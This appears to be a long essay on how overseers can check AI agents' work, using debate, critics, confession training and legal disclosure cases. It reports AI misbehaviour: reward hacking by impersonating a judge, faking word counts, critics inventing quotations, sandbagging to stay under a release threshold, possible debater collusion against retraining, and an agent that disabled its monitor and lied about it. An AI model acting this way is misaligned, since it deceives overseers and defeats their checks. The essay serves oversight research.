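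When sides were assigned and the judge could not see the article, debate led to more accurate answers than consultancy or unaided guessing for every judge except the weakest, Gemma 7B, which did no better with a debate than without one. When nothing was hidden from the judges, they were still more accurate with debate than with consultancy, but little or no more accurate than when they answered alone. Debate made the judge less accurate when it was the same model as the debaters.

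When the adviser chose its own side, it picked the right answer to 88% of the hidden-article questions. Judges then did better overall with the adviser than with a debate, but they tended to accept whatever the adviser chose, right or wrong. In a debate, they noticed a wrong choice far more often but also sometimes rejected a right one.

An overseer can work out which effect matters more for her. Let *p* be the share of questions on which the adviser is right. Let *L* be the accuracy she loses by switching to debate when the adviser is right, and *G* the accuracy she gains when it is wrong. Debate gives more correct verdicts when

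(1 − *p*)*G* > *pL*, or equivalently *p* < *G* / (*G* + *L*).

Suppose the overseer accepts 95% of right answers from a lone adviser and 88% in a debate, but rejects only 20% of wrong answers from the adviser and 60% in a debate. Then *L*, the drop in right answers accepted, is 7 points, and *G*, the rise in wrong answers rejected, is 40. Debate gives more correct verdicts when the adviser is right less than about 85% of the time. If accepting a wrong answer does five times as much harm as rejecting a right one, she should multiply *G* by five, which raises the threshold to about 97%. These figures are invented, but she can measure the real ones on questions whose answers she already knows. An adviser with a good record can also start to mislead her in a new kind of case, and she gets little warning of this when she relies on the adviser alone.

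### Does debate improve judgment, or only fetch evidence?

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* suggests that some of debate's advantage in hidden-text experiments may come from debaters finding evidence for the judge rather than from the judge evaluating arguments better, because the advantage shrinks when the judge can see the text. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) go further and call the hidden text an artificial barrier, since a judge with all the documents can still fall for a lie too sophisticated for her to follow. The 2024 experiments of Kenton and colleagues fit the first paper's explanation, because judges who could read the article did better than judges who watched a debate about it.

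But debaters do more than show the judge text. In the experiment by Michael and colleagues, judges were more accurate in debates than in consultancies, even though debates revealed less of the story on average (3.5% against 5.8%). An opponent changes which passages are revealed, and also makes an unanswered claim more credible, because the opponent had a reason to answer it and did not.

The dispute matters most to researchers asking whether people could use debate to supervise systems that reason better than they do, and less to an overseer who lacks access to the evidence and wants somebody to fetch the right parts. The hidden-text experiments closely resemble her situation, and on the modest reading they favour debate there. That reading also implies that she should skip the debate if she can be given the evidence and has time to read it.

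The experiments may make her task look easier than it is. Software guaranteed that every quotation was accurate, and a few quotations could usually settle the question. Suppose instead that two AI systems debate whether the overnight move damaged any customer record. The side arguing that it did can win by quoting one shortened address. The other side can't quote a million intact records, so its best evidence is that an opponent searched for damage and found none.

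An opponent's silence is stronger evidence that a move did no damage when the opponent is better at finding damage. Suppose one move in five damages something, and an opponent never invents damage. If the opponent finds existing damage 90% of the time, its silence lowers the probability of damage from 20% to 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.80), or about 2.4%. If it finds damage only half the time, its silence lowers the probability only to about 11%. To learn which figure is closer, the overseer could stage moves with known faults and see how many the opponent finds.

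### A single critic

Debate normally requires one side to oppose the answer even if it is right. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* tested a version without that requirement. One model solved a problem and defended its solution, and a critic then decided whether to agree. A weaker model saw the problem, the solution and the arguments, and judged whether the solution was correct. In the baseline, the solver defended its solution without a critic. The problems were 976 programming tasks and 120 visual logic puzzles.

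The researchers scored judges with macro-F1, the average of one F1 score for "correct" verdicts and another for "incorrect" verdicts. Each F1 is 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*), where *P* is the share of the judge's verdicts of that type that were right and *R* is the share of solutions truly of that type that the judge identified. A judge who approves everything therefore scores badly even if most solutions are correct.

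| Solver and critic / judge | Task | Change when a critic joined, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0, or +7.3 with a simpler prompt |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 / Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4, not significant |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2, not significant |

In the three pairings that improved, the critic was better than the judge alone at telling right solutions from wrong ones. In the other two, it had no real advantage. A common reason for expecting critics to help is that they are better at checking solutions than at producing them. This was true of all five critics, so it did not predict which pairings would improve.

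The judges also treated criticism differently. In the pairings that improved, judges who reached the right verdict had nearly always worked through the solution themselves, with or without a critic. In the gpt-oss pairing, the share who did so fell from 67–82% without a critic to 16–31% with one, as the judge began to summarise the critic instead of checking it. The critic's advantage and the judge's checking went together in all five pairings, so we can't tell from the experiment which mattered more, and five pairings are too few for a general rule.

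Where a critic helped, nearly all the benefit came from its opening statement. In 94% to 99% of cases, judges who read only the opening statements reached the same verdict as judges who also read rebuttals. So when the judge can see what the critic is talking about, one independent criticism can substitute for a full debate and takes less effort.

That condition fails when only the AI systems can see the evidence. If a critic says "the log contains a truncation warning", the overseer can't check the claim. She could if the critic said "line 412,806 reads 'value truncated to column width'" and somebody opened the log at that line for her. So before she relies on a critic, she needs a way to retrieve the individual items it cites, even if she can't have the whole record.

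### People and AI models as judges

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* tested judges who already held opinions. The researchers wrote pairs of true and false statements about ten little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life. Roughly half the judges began with a mistaken general belief about the topic. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides. In the human experiments, which involved 507 people, debate raised judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy left it roughly unchanged (51.3% before and 48.8% after).

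The debate group started ten points lower, so it had more room to improve, and its members were still wrong about two times in five. However, judges were more accurate when they were confident. In the combined data from the ordinary debates and from groups that then discussed them, 61.3% of all judgments were right, compared with 74.0% of those made with a reported confidence of at least 75 out of 100. An overseer could act on confident verdicts and send the others for further checking. Combining several judges' votes, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Discussion among the judges after the debate did not improve accuracy.

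AI judges gave mixed results. Without any planted beliefs, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that drop could be due to chance, and the small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The researchers think the models already knew many of the facts, so debaters had little new to tell them. This would also explain why AI judges improved so much in the experiments by Khan and colleagues, where the story was hidden and the judges started near chance.

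Better judges tend to get more out of a debate. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) paired debaters and judges of many ability levels. On most of their question sets, judges became harder to mislead as their general ability rose. On a test of common misconceptions, more able debaters were no better at misleading judges. An overseer who uses an AI judge should therefore try a stronger model before adding rounds of argument, and should check that the judge doesn't answer from memory, for instance by asking it the questions without the debate.

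### Using debate to train a model

All these experiments used models that had finished training. A model trained on a judge's verdicts can learn to exploit the judge's mistakes, which researchers call reward hacking. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested whether a critic prevents this. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class as both solver and critic on mathematics problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. The judge voted eight times on each solution. If a fraction *r* of the votes favoured the solution, the solver received a reward of *r* and the critic 1 − *r*.

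Without a critic, the solver's rewards rose while its accuracy fell. It learned to insert text impersonating the judge, and by 60% of the way through training it did so in almost every solution. With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when an automatic check of the answers replaced the judge. Adding the critic therefore closed about 45% of the gap between the weak judge alone and the automatic check. Accuracy also stayed near its peak, which is more useful because a developer whose task has no automatic check can't tell when accuracy has peaked, and so can't stop training then.

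The critic could exploit the judge too. In early trials it wrote longer and longer criticisms and won almost every case because the judge favoured length. Limits of up to 150 words stopped this, but they leave less room to explain a subtle error. The researchers told some critics to confirm correct solutions, but those critics learned in training to attack anyway because they gained nothing by admitting that a solution was right.

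Adding a round in which the solver answered the critic made no difference with the normal judge, but it helped considerably when the researchers weakened the judge by switching off its private reasoning and limiting its replies to 50 words. Without this rebuttal, the critic often made up quotations from the solution, and the weakened judge often accepted them even though it had the solution in front of it. A judge that can't see the source would be even easier to fool this way, so for such a judge, software that verifies quotations has to be in place before training starts.

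### Advisers that try to agree

Jiang and colleagues had two AI models cooperate instead of debate. They used 620 expert-level questions on which the models disagreed and one was right. For up to five turns, the models looked for the premise or step they disagreed on, and each could keep its answer or adopt the other's. A weaker model then gave the verdict. Its accuracy averaged 62.1%, compared with 49.2% after a debate, 57.0% when it read the two models' separate arguments, and 19.6% with no help.

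On every question, one of the two models was right, so a judge could have scored 50% by tossing a coin. These judges therefore learned almost nothing from debate. Cooperation did not make them good judges either. GPT-4o-mini accepted the models' agreed answer in at least 99.5% of cases, so its verdict depended almost entirely on whether the two models had agreed on the right answer. An overseer who always followed the generally stronger model of each pair would have been right 64.6% of the time, slightly more often than with cooperation. She would need to know which model was stronger, but she could find out with a short test on questions with known answers.

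The method also assumes that both models are honest. If they agree on a false answer, by mistake or on purpose, the judge hears no objection. Its advantage over debate disappeared when the judge was stronger. Cooperation therefore suits a weak judge who has reason to trust both advisers. Someone who oversees a system because she doesn't trust it is rarely in that position.

### Identical models on both sides

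Using the same model on both sides of a debate equalizes the debaters' skill, and Michael and colleagues suggest that it may also equalize their access to information. But access depends on the files, accounts and memory that each copy receives. Suppose the agent that moved the database debates a fresh copy of itself. The original has its memory of the night's work and can log in to both servers, while the copy has only the log, which the original could have edited. Despite their identical weights, they are in the position of a company and an outsider suing it. Equality of arms would require the overseer to give the copy its own read-only account on both servers and a record of everything the original saw.

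Even with identical files, the two copies may not argue equally well. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* measured four models' opinions on moral and other contested questions and then had them debate. Models won more often when they defended what they already believed. If a model is wrong about the database, the copy assigned the true answer has to argue against its own belief, which gives the copy defending the error an advantage. In the same study, the second speaker won more often when it could read the first speaker's argument before replying, so both sides should submit each round simultaneously.

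Identical models also tend to miss the same things. Suppose each reviewer misses a fraction *m* of faults, and let *ρ* be the correlation between their misses, from 0 for independent reviewers to 1 for reviewers who always miss the same faults. Then both miss

*m*² + *ρm*(1 − *m*)

of the faults. If each misses 20%, two independent reviewers together miss 4%, but reviewers with a correlation of 0.5 miss 12%. With a correlation of 1, the second reviewer contributes nothing. An overseer can estimate *ρ* by planting faults and recording which ones each model finds.

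AI judges drawn from the same model show a related weakness. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, researchers gave some judges true beliefs and others false ones, then let panels of three discuss their verdicts. When all three were copies of Claude Sonnet 4, a judge outnumbered two to one abandoned a right answer 25.8% of the time and a wrong answer 17.7% of the time. In panels of different models, outnumbered judges abandoned right answers 18.7% of the time and wrong answers 25.8% of the time. The mixed panels also had varied personas, which may explain part of the difference.

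Debaters might also collude. Engels and colleagues note that their debates assume real opposition, whereas advanced agents might cooperate to deceive the judge. If the debaters' rewards add up to a fixed total, a debater that keeps quiet about its opponent's error gives up reward, which discourages collusion. But this works only on debaters that care more about reward than about a shared aim, such as keeping both copies of the same model from being retrained. Models from different developers are less likely to share such an aim, or the same blind spots, although they may differ in skill. A direct test is to give both debaters access to a fault that harms one side's case and count how often the other side mentions it.

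Choosing different debaters does not help a judge whose evidence may be false. Software can confirm that a quoted line appears in a log, but not that the log is accurate. Very long arguments are a separate problem because they can contain a flaw that neither debater can find.

### A selection procedure

An overseer can start from her access map and find the row below that describes her main problem. If she has several problems, she should deal with altered evidence first, because every other scheme depends on genuine evidence. If she lacks both access and ability, she should find a more able judge before arranging a debate, since the weakest judge in the 2024 experiments by Kenton and colleagues gained nothing from debate even when the text was hidden from it.

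| Main problem | What to try | What to measure first |
|---|---|---|
| The AI could have altered the evidence | An independent record, before any of the schemes below | Whether the two records match |
| She could read the evidence but doesn't have it | Obtaining the evidence | Reading time against time available |
| Only AI systems can read it, but she can verify quotations | Debate, with equal access for both sides | Her accuracy unaided, with one adviser and with debate; how often opponents raise planted faults |
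| Only an AI can read it, and it is rarely wrong about matters where errors are cheap | One adviser that must quote its evidence | How often it is wrong, and how often she accepts its wrong answers |
| She sees the evidence but finds it hard to judge | One critic | Whether it classifies answers better than she does; how often she checks its points |
| Two trustworthy systems disagree and the judge is weak | Joint resolution of the disagreement | How often they agree on a wrong answer |

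For these measurements, she needs questions that resemble the real work and have known answers. With only 100 questions under each scheme, a 10-point difference in accuracy, such as 84% against 74%, has a margin of error of about 11 points, so she could not rule out chance. About 250 questions under each scheme would give her roughly a four-in-five chance of detecting a difference that size. If she can't run that many, she should look for larger effects, such as whether an opponent finds nearly all the planted faults or only half.

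She should also record wrong acceptances and wrong rejections separately, because a scheme that makes her more suspicious of every answer can catch more bad work without making her better at telling it from good work. She should repeat the trial whenever somebody replaces one of the models, since the critic's advantage over the judge can disappear when either changes.

The operations manager can check the log against the hosting provider's record and have the address columns compared without a debate. For questions that nobody can settle with a query, such as whether the agent had a good reason to create a table on a third server, she gives a model from another developer read-only access to everything the agent used. She then has the agent and the model argue in simultaneous rounds, and the administrator looks up each line they quote.

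## Making the AI hand over evidence against itself

A read-only account shows the second model what is on the servers now, which may not include scripts the agent wrote and discarded or tests that failed before the one it reported. To learn about these, the overseer has to make the agent produce its own records, including those that count against it. Courts impose this kind of disclosure duty on prosecutors, and their judgments show that how well the duty works depends heavily on what it covers, who decides what is relevant, when the holder must hand over the evidence, and who checks compliance.

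### Disclosure after the verdict

A jury in Sheffield convicted Derek Edwards of a robbery and two burglaries in 1984, by ten votes to two. The main evidence was confessions that the police said he had made but declined to sign. Edwards said the police had invented them. The police didn't tell the defence that the robbery victim, who thought she would recognise her attacker, had failed to pick out Edwards from albums containing his photograph. They also didn't disclose that they had found two fingerprints at the scene, both left by a neighbour who often visited, and an officer testified that there were none. Both facts would have helped Edwards's lawyer attack the credibility of the police, on whose word the case depended, though neither proved him innocent.

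In *Edwards v. the United Kingdom* (1992), the European Court of Human Rights held that the failure to disclose these facts made the trial defective. But it found no violation of Article 6, by seven votes to two, because the English Court of Appeal had later examined the new facts and upheld the convictions, and Edwards's lawyers could have asked that court to hear the officers again but did not. Judge De Meyer, dissenting, found it hard to understand how the appeal judges could assume that the jury would have reached the same verdict. If one more juror had sided with Edwards, the jury could not have convicted him.

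Late disclosure has the same weakness in AI oversight, because whoever reviews the new evidence starts from a decision already made. The damage may also be irreversible by then. If the operations manager hears about the shortened addresses after the company has switched off the old server and erased its backups, nobody can restore the missing text. The agent should therefore tell her before she accepts the work.

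### When the investigator decides what is relevant

The *Edwards* judgment cites an English ruling from 1985 that the police should give prosecuting counsel every statement they have taken, rather than choose which ones counsel receives. *Natunen v. Finland* (2009) shows what can happen when investigators choose. Finnish police had tapped the phones of three men suspected of smuggling amphetamine, and the prosecution produced 21 calls and seven text messages. The defendants said they had been planning to buy weapons, not drugs. Natunen, one of the three, asked for the remaining calls, which he said would prove this, but the police had destroyed them. The law at the time required the police to destroy recordings unrelated to the suspected offence once they had checked them. The Finnish courts then rejected the weapons story, partly because only the defendants' testimony supported it.

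The European Court unanimously found a violation, although it blamed the law rather than any misconduct. The police had a legal duty to consider facts on both sides, but the Court did not accept that they could decide alone what was relevant. Investigators looking for evidence of a drug deal can sincerely judge a call about guns irrelevant. The government argued that Natunen could have described the calls earlier, but the Court did not expect him to volunteer evidence of a different crime. Finland amended the law from 2004, and police now keep such recordings until the case is finally over.

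An honest AI can make the same mistake as an honest police officer. If the database agent reads the warning about column width as a note on formatting, it will leave the warning out of a summary it believes is complete. Making the agent more honest would not correct this, so somebody who doesn't share its view of the work has to look at what it left out.

Keeping everything can expose private information. In a concurring opinion available on the legal database Lexploria, a judge in another case about telephone recordings wrote that the affected person or an independent authority should decide what is irrelevant. But the judge also urged officials to destroy irrelevant recordings quickly, because some had been leaked or used in political smears. The same concern applies to an agent's logs, which may contain customers' personal details. The company can forbid deletion while the review is open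 and require it soon after the review closes.

In *Leas v. Estonia* (2012), the evidence still existed but the accused could not find out what it was. Leas, the mayor of a small municipality, was on trial for taking bribes. The prosecutor had selected evidence from a police surveillance file, and Leas asked to see the rest so that he could choose his own evidence and check that the surveillance was lawful. The trial court twice ordered the police to give him access. The police first refused to admit his lawyer, then showed Leas and his lawyer only the surveillance authorisations and material that was already in evidence.

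The European Court found a violation. Nobody had told Leas why the police were withholding the rest of the file, what kind of material it was, or whether any undisclosed evidence existed. He learned only afterwards, from the prosecutor, that the trial judge had examined the file. The government objected that he had never specified what he wanted from it. European courts may expect an accused person to give specific reasons for a request, but that is hard to do for documents he has never heard of. A schedule, which is a list describing each withheld item and the reason for withholding it, would have given Leas something to challenge.

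### Predicting the verdict before the trial

American law gives the holder an even harder decision. The rule in *Brady v. Maryland* covers favourable evidence only if it is "material". In *United States v. Bagley* (1985), the Supreme Court defined evidence as material if there is a reasonable probability that disclosing it would have changed the result. In *Kyles v. Whitley* (1995), the Court told prosecutors to estimate the combined effect of everything they had not disclosed, and to disclose once there was a reasonable probability of it changing the result. The Court gave prosecutors this responsibility because only they can know what they have not disclosed.

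A National Registry of Exonerations report on official misconduct, reproduced in full in *Declaration of Jessica Weinstock-Paredes* (2023), argues that nobody can apply this materiality test well before a trial. The prosecutor doesn't yet know what the jury will hear, since witnesses may change their stories or do badly under questioning. She also can't know what leads the defence would follow if it had the evidence. As an adversary who is usually confident of winning, she will tend to think that one more document would make no difference. *The Brady Materiality Standard* (Garrett and Gershowitz, 2026) quotes Justice Thurgood Marshall's warning, in his *Bagley* dissent, that the test invites a prosecutor "to gamble, to play the odds". For example, if one concealment in five comes to light and courts call half of those immaterial, they will find a violation in only one concealment in ten.

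Considering each item of evidence separately can hide their combined effect. Suppose the overseer thinks there is a 10% chance that the database move damaged some data, and would reject the work if that chance rose above 50%. The agent holds three independent pieces of evidence: a warning about column width, a new database that takes up less space than it should, and a failed test. Each is three times as likely if the move damaged something. The starting odds of damage are 1 to 9. Any one item raises them to 3 to 9, a probability of 25%, which is still below her threshold. All three together raise them to 27 to 9, or 75%, so she would reject the work. An agent that honestly applied the materiality test to one item at a time would hand over nothing. *Kyles* forbids this approach, but to assess the evidence as a whole, the agent would still need to know the overseer's starting estimate, her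 threshold and whatever she had heard from other people.

Even after a trial, judges find it difficult to decide whether withheld evidence was material. Garrett and Gershowitz analysed more than 100 rulings from 2015 to 2019 in which courts agreed that the prosecution had withheld favourable evidence but decided it was not material. In 77% of them, the evidence could only have been used to discredit a witness. The cases included more than 20 undisclosed plea deals and five payments to witnesses. Most courts examined the withheld evidence in detail, but in nearly 10% of cases they considered only how guilty the defendant looked on the trial evidence. An overseer can fall into the same habit, because almost any missing item will seem unimportant if the AI's summary is convincing and the row counts match.

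Other American rules don't use this test. The American Bar Association's model rule requires prosecutors to disclose evidence that tends to negate guilt, whether or not it would change the outcome. Every state has adopted that rule or a similar one, but courts rarely overturn a conviction because a prosecutor broke it. An overseer can likewise consider the evidence's likely effect on the result when deciding whether to have the work redone, but that effect should play no part in what the agent must hand over.

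### How often officials concealed evidence

The Registry report, *Government Misconduct and Convicting the Innocent* (Gross, Possley and colleagues, 2021), covers the first 2,400 people in its database, all of whom American authorities had cleared after new evidence of innocence emerged. Officials had concealed evidence favourable to the defence in 44% of all cases and 61% of murder cases. The researchers counted concealment whether it was deliberate or negligent, and whether or not a court would call the evidence material.

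In the best-known case, a Texas jury convicted Michael Morton of murdering his wife in 1987. Police and prosecutors knew that neighbours had seen a man park a green van and walk into the woods behind the house, and that someone had tried to use the victim's credit card while Morton was in custody. They also knew that the couple's three-year-old son had described "a monster" killing his mother while his father was away. The defence received none of this, and Morton was cleared only after 24 years, when DNA tests pointed to another man. Texas then passed a law requiring prosecutors to give the defence extensive information about the investigation before trial.

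The 44% figure shows that a formal duty to disclose evidence, with the holder deciding what falls under it, failed more than a thousand people who were later cleared. It does not show how often prosecutors hide evidence in ordinary cases. Exonerated people are a small and unusual group, and some are cleared because concealed evidence is found, which probably raises the figure. But nobody can count concealment that still hasn't come to light. MSUToday (2025) reported that official misconduct of any kind contributed to 71% of the exonerations recorded for 2024, compared with 54% in the earlier report. Many exonerations concern old trials, so the increase does not show that officials are behaving worse now.

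### A disclosure rule for the database agent

The overseer could require the agent to hand over, before she accepts its work, everything that raises or lowers the probability of any claim in its report. The agent would have to list whatever it withholds and give a reason for each item, and someone other than the agent would decide whether each reason is good enough. The agent would also have to keep all its records until she closes the review and report anything relevant that it finds later.

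The rule covers evidence on both sides because the agent may not know which side an item supports. It also covers evidence about evidence, such as a test that the agent ran three times and reported once. For the log of 1,000,000 entries, the schedule might look like this:

| Log entries | Number | Agent's proposal | Administrator's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning about column width | 1 | Hand over | Accept, and compare the address columns |
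| Commands that created, changed or deleted tables | 240 | Withhold as routine | Hand over |
| Confirmations that a batch of rows was copied | 940,000 | Withhold as routine | Withhold, but keep available for searches |
| Connection and timing messages | 59,759 | Withhold as routine | Withhold, but keep available for searches |

The counts add up to the full log, so the agent cannot drop a category without leaving a gap. Among the 240 commands, the administrator finds one that created a customer table on a third server, but none that deleted it. This could have stayed hidden without the agent lying, simply because it regarded temporary tables as routine.

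A schedule cannot reveal an entry that the agent removed from the log before counting, so the administrator should compare the 240 commands with the hosting provider's record. She should also write down what she opened and why she agreed to each withholding, since in *Leas* nobody could tell from the court records how much of the file the judge had read. If the administrator has no time, a model from another developer could make the first decisions, and the overseer could overrule it. A copy of the agent would be a poor choice because it would probably also classify temporary tables as routine.

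The police in *Leas* ignored two court orders. A company can make orders like these harder to ignore by having the hosting provider send its records straight to the administrator, and by keeping the old server running until she has them. Some items, such as passwords, may have to stay secret, and there are far too many withheld entries for anyone to read. Both problems need further procedures, but the overseer can at least see from the schedule that these items exist.

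### Whether models mention what influenced them

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This looks like a ready-made disclosure, and researchers have tested how complete it is by planting hints. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) describes the usual method. Researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with an added line such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is C", where C is an option the model did not choose the first time. If the model switches to C, they check whether its reasoning mentions the professor. If it doesn't, the model has probably left out what changed its answer.

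*Lie to Me* (2026) reviews the results of such tests. Three reasoning models, QwQ-32b, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and DeepSeek-R1, were substantially more faithful than models without reasoning training, meaning their stated reasoning reflected more of what influenced them. But that test used one set of questions and only one kind of hint, an appeal to somebody's opinion. Other researchers found that reasoning was still often unfaithful on ordinary prompts without planted hints. Another study suggests that a model's internal drafts may be more faithful than its visible output, so an overseer should ask for the drafts as well as the final report. *Lie to Me* also notes evidence that faithfulness varies with the task, so she can infer little about a model's faithfulness in database work from a good score on exam questions.

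*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* disputes what these tests measure, arguing that reasoning can be faithful without naming the hint. A model can also mention a hint that had no effect on it, so searching the text for the word "professor" can mislead in both directions. The paper's experiments used small models, with at most eight billion parameters, but the logical point applies to larger ones. The argument is a good reason not to call a model deceptive just because it left out a hint. It helps the overseer less, because she needs to know about the professor even if the omission was honest, and an accurate account of only some of the reasons for an answer is still incomplete disclosure.

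### Training models to confess

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes training a version of GPT-5 Thinking to write a second report, called a confession, after its main answer. The confession lists every instruction the answer should have followed, assesses whether it did, and notes any doubts. A separate model scores the confession for honesty alone, and that score never affects the reward for the main answer. A model that admits to cheating therefore keeps any reward it gained by cheating and earns more for the admission. Prosecutors, by contrast, make their own case harder to win when they disclose evidence that helps the defence.

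*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains why training a model to confess might work even if the model scoring the confessions is easy to fool. Suppose the scoring model accepts a false confession with probability *q* and an honest admission with probability *h*. Honesty earns more reward on average whenever *h* > *q*. A model that cheated on purpose can usually point to how it did so, so its admission is easy to check and *h* is high.

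OpenAI tested the idea by training a model with a judge that was bad at counting words. One task was to write a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model learned to write "(12)" after sentences of other lengths, and the judge increasingly accepted this. The same judge also scored the model's confessions, yet they became more accurate during training, and by the end the model admitted nearly every failure.

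On tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke an instruction and then failed to confess in 4.4% of cases on average. OpenAI defines this as a share of all cases, including those in which the model behaved well. The model therefore failed to confess 8.8% of its misbehaviour if it misbehaved in half of the cases, but 44% if it misbehaved in a tenth of them. An overseer who sees a figure like this should ask how often the model misbehaved.

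In January 2026, Barak and colleagues reported further results with an improved version of the training. When the model had misbehaved, training made it more likely to say plainly that it had broken an instruction, instead of saying it was unsure. Results got worse on a test of sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly, in which the model had read that a score above 50% would prevent its release. Most of the failures were borderline, with the model admitting that it gave wrong answers but not that it did so to stay under the limit.

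They also tested whether a second model, acting as a monitor, did better with confessions or with chains of thought. Some of the tests were about whether a hint or bias had influenced the answer. In many cases the monitor did worse with confessions, though in some they helped. The researchers regard the two as complementary, partly because confessions still worked when the model wrote no chain of thought.

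### How far to rely on a self-report

A defender of self-reports can argue that they take almost no effort and catch honest mistakes. If the agent writes that the new address column may be too short, the administrator can check in minutes without taking the agent's word for it. The report can save her a long search even if she distrusts the agent or some details are wrong, as long as she can tell from it where to look.

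The claim about honest mistakes needs qualifying, because OpenAI found that the model's failures to confess came mostly from confusion, when the instructions were ambiguous or the model had not detected its own error. Self-reports therefore work better for faults the model has detected, such as a skipped test or an invented result, than for mistakes it has missed. For example, an agent that misread the column-width warning would sincerely report that all was well.

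The overseer's choice of questions also matters. Barak and colleagues warn that a model may confess honestly when asked about something but not volunteer what people didn't know to ask about. "Did you follow your instructions?" might not reveal the third server, especially if no instruction mentioned temporary copies. "List every table, file and account you created anywhere, and say whether it still exists" probably would. The overseer can write such questions from the rows of her access map, then add one about any evidence the map leaves out.

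Models also sometimes lie in their reports. In October, an OpenAI agent removed its monitor while copying code and then told a human programmer that it had not, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026). The overseer should therefore act on admissions, but she should skip other checks after a clean report only if she has measured how often the agent misses faults.

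She can find this out by running practice moves with planted faults. If the agent reports all 60 of 60 faults, she can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than about 5% of faults like those, because an agent that missed 5% would report all 60 only about 4.6% of the time (0.95⁶⁰). This assumes that the agent cannot tell practice from real work, and it doesn't cover faults that nobody thought to plant.

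The overseer should be careful about how the agent's admissions are used. OpenAI's method depends on never lowering a model's reward because of what it confesses. If the company used the agent's admissions to mark down the original work in later training, the agent would do better by keeping quiet. She can still reject the move and have the administrator restore the addresses from the old database and delete the copy on the third server. If she finds a fault that the agent should have disclosed, she can count the omission against its report.

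## Handling more evidence than the judge can read

An agent can follow a broad disclosure rule and still leave its overseer uninformed. If the database agent sends the operations manager all 1,000,000 log entries without comment, she receives the truncation warning but has almost no chance of reading it. Lawyers call this a data dump when a party does it on purpose. An agent can also do it innocently, because sending everything looks safer than choosing. Either way, she needs a way to find the few entries worth reading, and whoever controls how they are selected largely decides what she sees.

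### Twenty million emails in Iceland

*Sigurður Einarsson and Others v. Iceland* (2019) arose from the collapse of the bank Kaupþing in October 2008. A special prosecutor charged the bank's chairman, its chief executive and two other men over the sale of about 5% of its shares to a company owned by a Qatari sheikh. The bank had lent the money for the purchase. Icelandic courts convicted all four, who then complained to the European Court of Human Rights that they had not had proper access to the evidence.

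Investigators had seized a huge amount of data, including an estimated 20 million emails, according to the government. They searched it by keyword with a program called Clearwell, which produced three folders holding about 776,000 documents. They then selected an investigation file by searching these folders further and reading some of the documents. The prosecution gave the trial court about 6,300 pages. The defence received those pages and could consult the investigation file, but could not run its own searches on anything else. It asked for a list of the documents in the three folders or, failing that, of those matching 15 search terms. The trial court refused because no such lists existed and the police had no duty to create them. The government later said that a list of the folders' contents would have run to about 15,000 pages.

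The European Court treated the full collection differently from the documents that the keyword searches had tagged. It accepted that prosecutors may sift a mass of raw data, though the defence should in principle have a say in the criteria for relevance. The Court thought the full collection gave the prosecutors no advantage, because they did not know what most of it contained. Letting the defence search it without saying what they hoped to find would have been a "fishing expedition". Investigators had reviewed the tagged documents, however, and had decided without the defence or a judge which to leave out. Further searches of these documents would have been fairly simple, and the Court thought the privacy problems could be overcome. Refusing the defence such a search would therefore in principle raise an issue under Article 6.

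Even so, the Court found no violation on this point. The defendants had complained often to the prosecution, but they had never formally asked a court for access to the full collection or for new searches, and had not specified the type of evidence they wanted. They also had rough overviews of what the police had seized. (The Court did find the trial unfair for an unrelated reason, which was that the son of one of the appeal judges had worked for the bank.)

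In his *Partly Dissenting Opinion* (2019), Judge Darian Pavli disagreed with the majority about the data. He compared their demand for specifics to asking for the exact location of a needle in a haystack. He wrote that a search by the defence would have been no more of a fishing expedition than the prosecution's own. He also pointed out that the defence had asked for keyword lists and the courts had refused. In his view, prosecutors had advantages even with data they had not read, because they had more time, more staff and better knowledge of the material. He would have required them to give the defence comparable search tools by default, and would have had a judge approve the arrangements early.

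The majority's reasoning about the full collection depends on the prosecutors not having read all of it, and the same often isn't true of an AI agent and its log. An agent may have processed every entry, in which case the whole log resembles the tagged documents. If the agent only ran a search program over the log, the company can record which entries the program returned to the agent. The overseer should have somebody first search the entries that the agent saw but left out of its report.

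### Search tools, indexes, search terms and time

In *Rook v. Germany* (2019), decided seven weeks later, the defence did get to search. Michael Rook, a manager at an electronics retailer, stood trial for taking bribes. Police had recorded about 45,000 phone calls and seized some 14 million electronic files. They put 28 call transcripts and about 1,100 of the electronic files into the case file. Rook's lawyer could listen to the calls at a police station, where officers retrieved those that matched search parameters he chose. They later gave him a list of the retrieved calls with times and phone numbers.

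The files caused more trouble. The police had loaded them into a forensic program that cost €4,031.72, and the trial court refused to buy the lawyer a licence. On 4 September 2012, three months after the hearings began and three and a half months before the verdict, he received a copy that free software could read. To read everything before the verdict, he would have had to get through about 130,000 files a day.

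The European Court unanimously found no violation, because the defence needed only an effective opportunity to identify the items it thought relevant and then read those. Generally, the defence must be able to read in full only the material that the authorities had already judged relevant. The Court also noted that only one of Rook's three lawyers had looked at the data, and that Rook was well placed to know what to look for. An overseer does not have that advantage, because she took no part in the agent's work.

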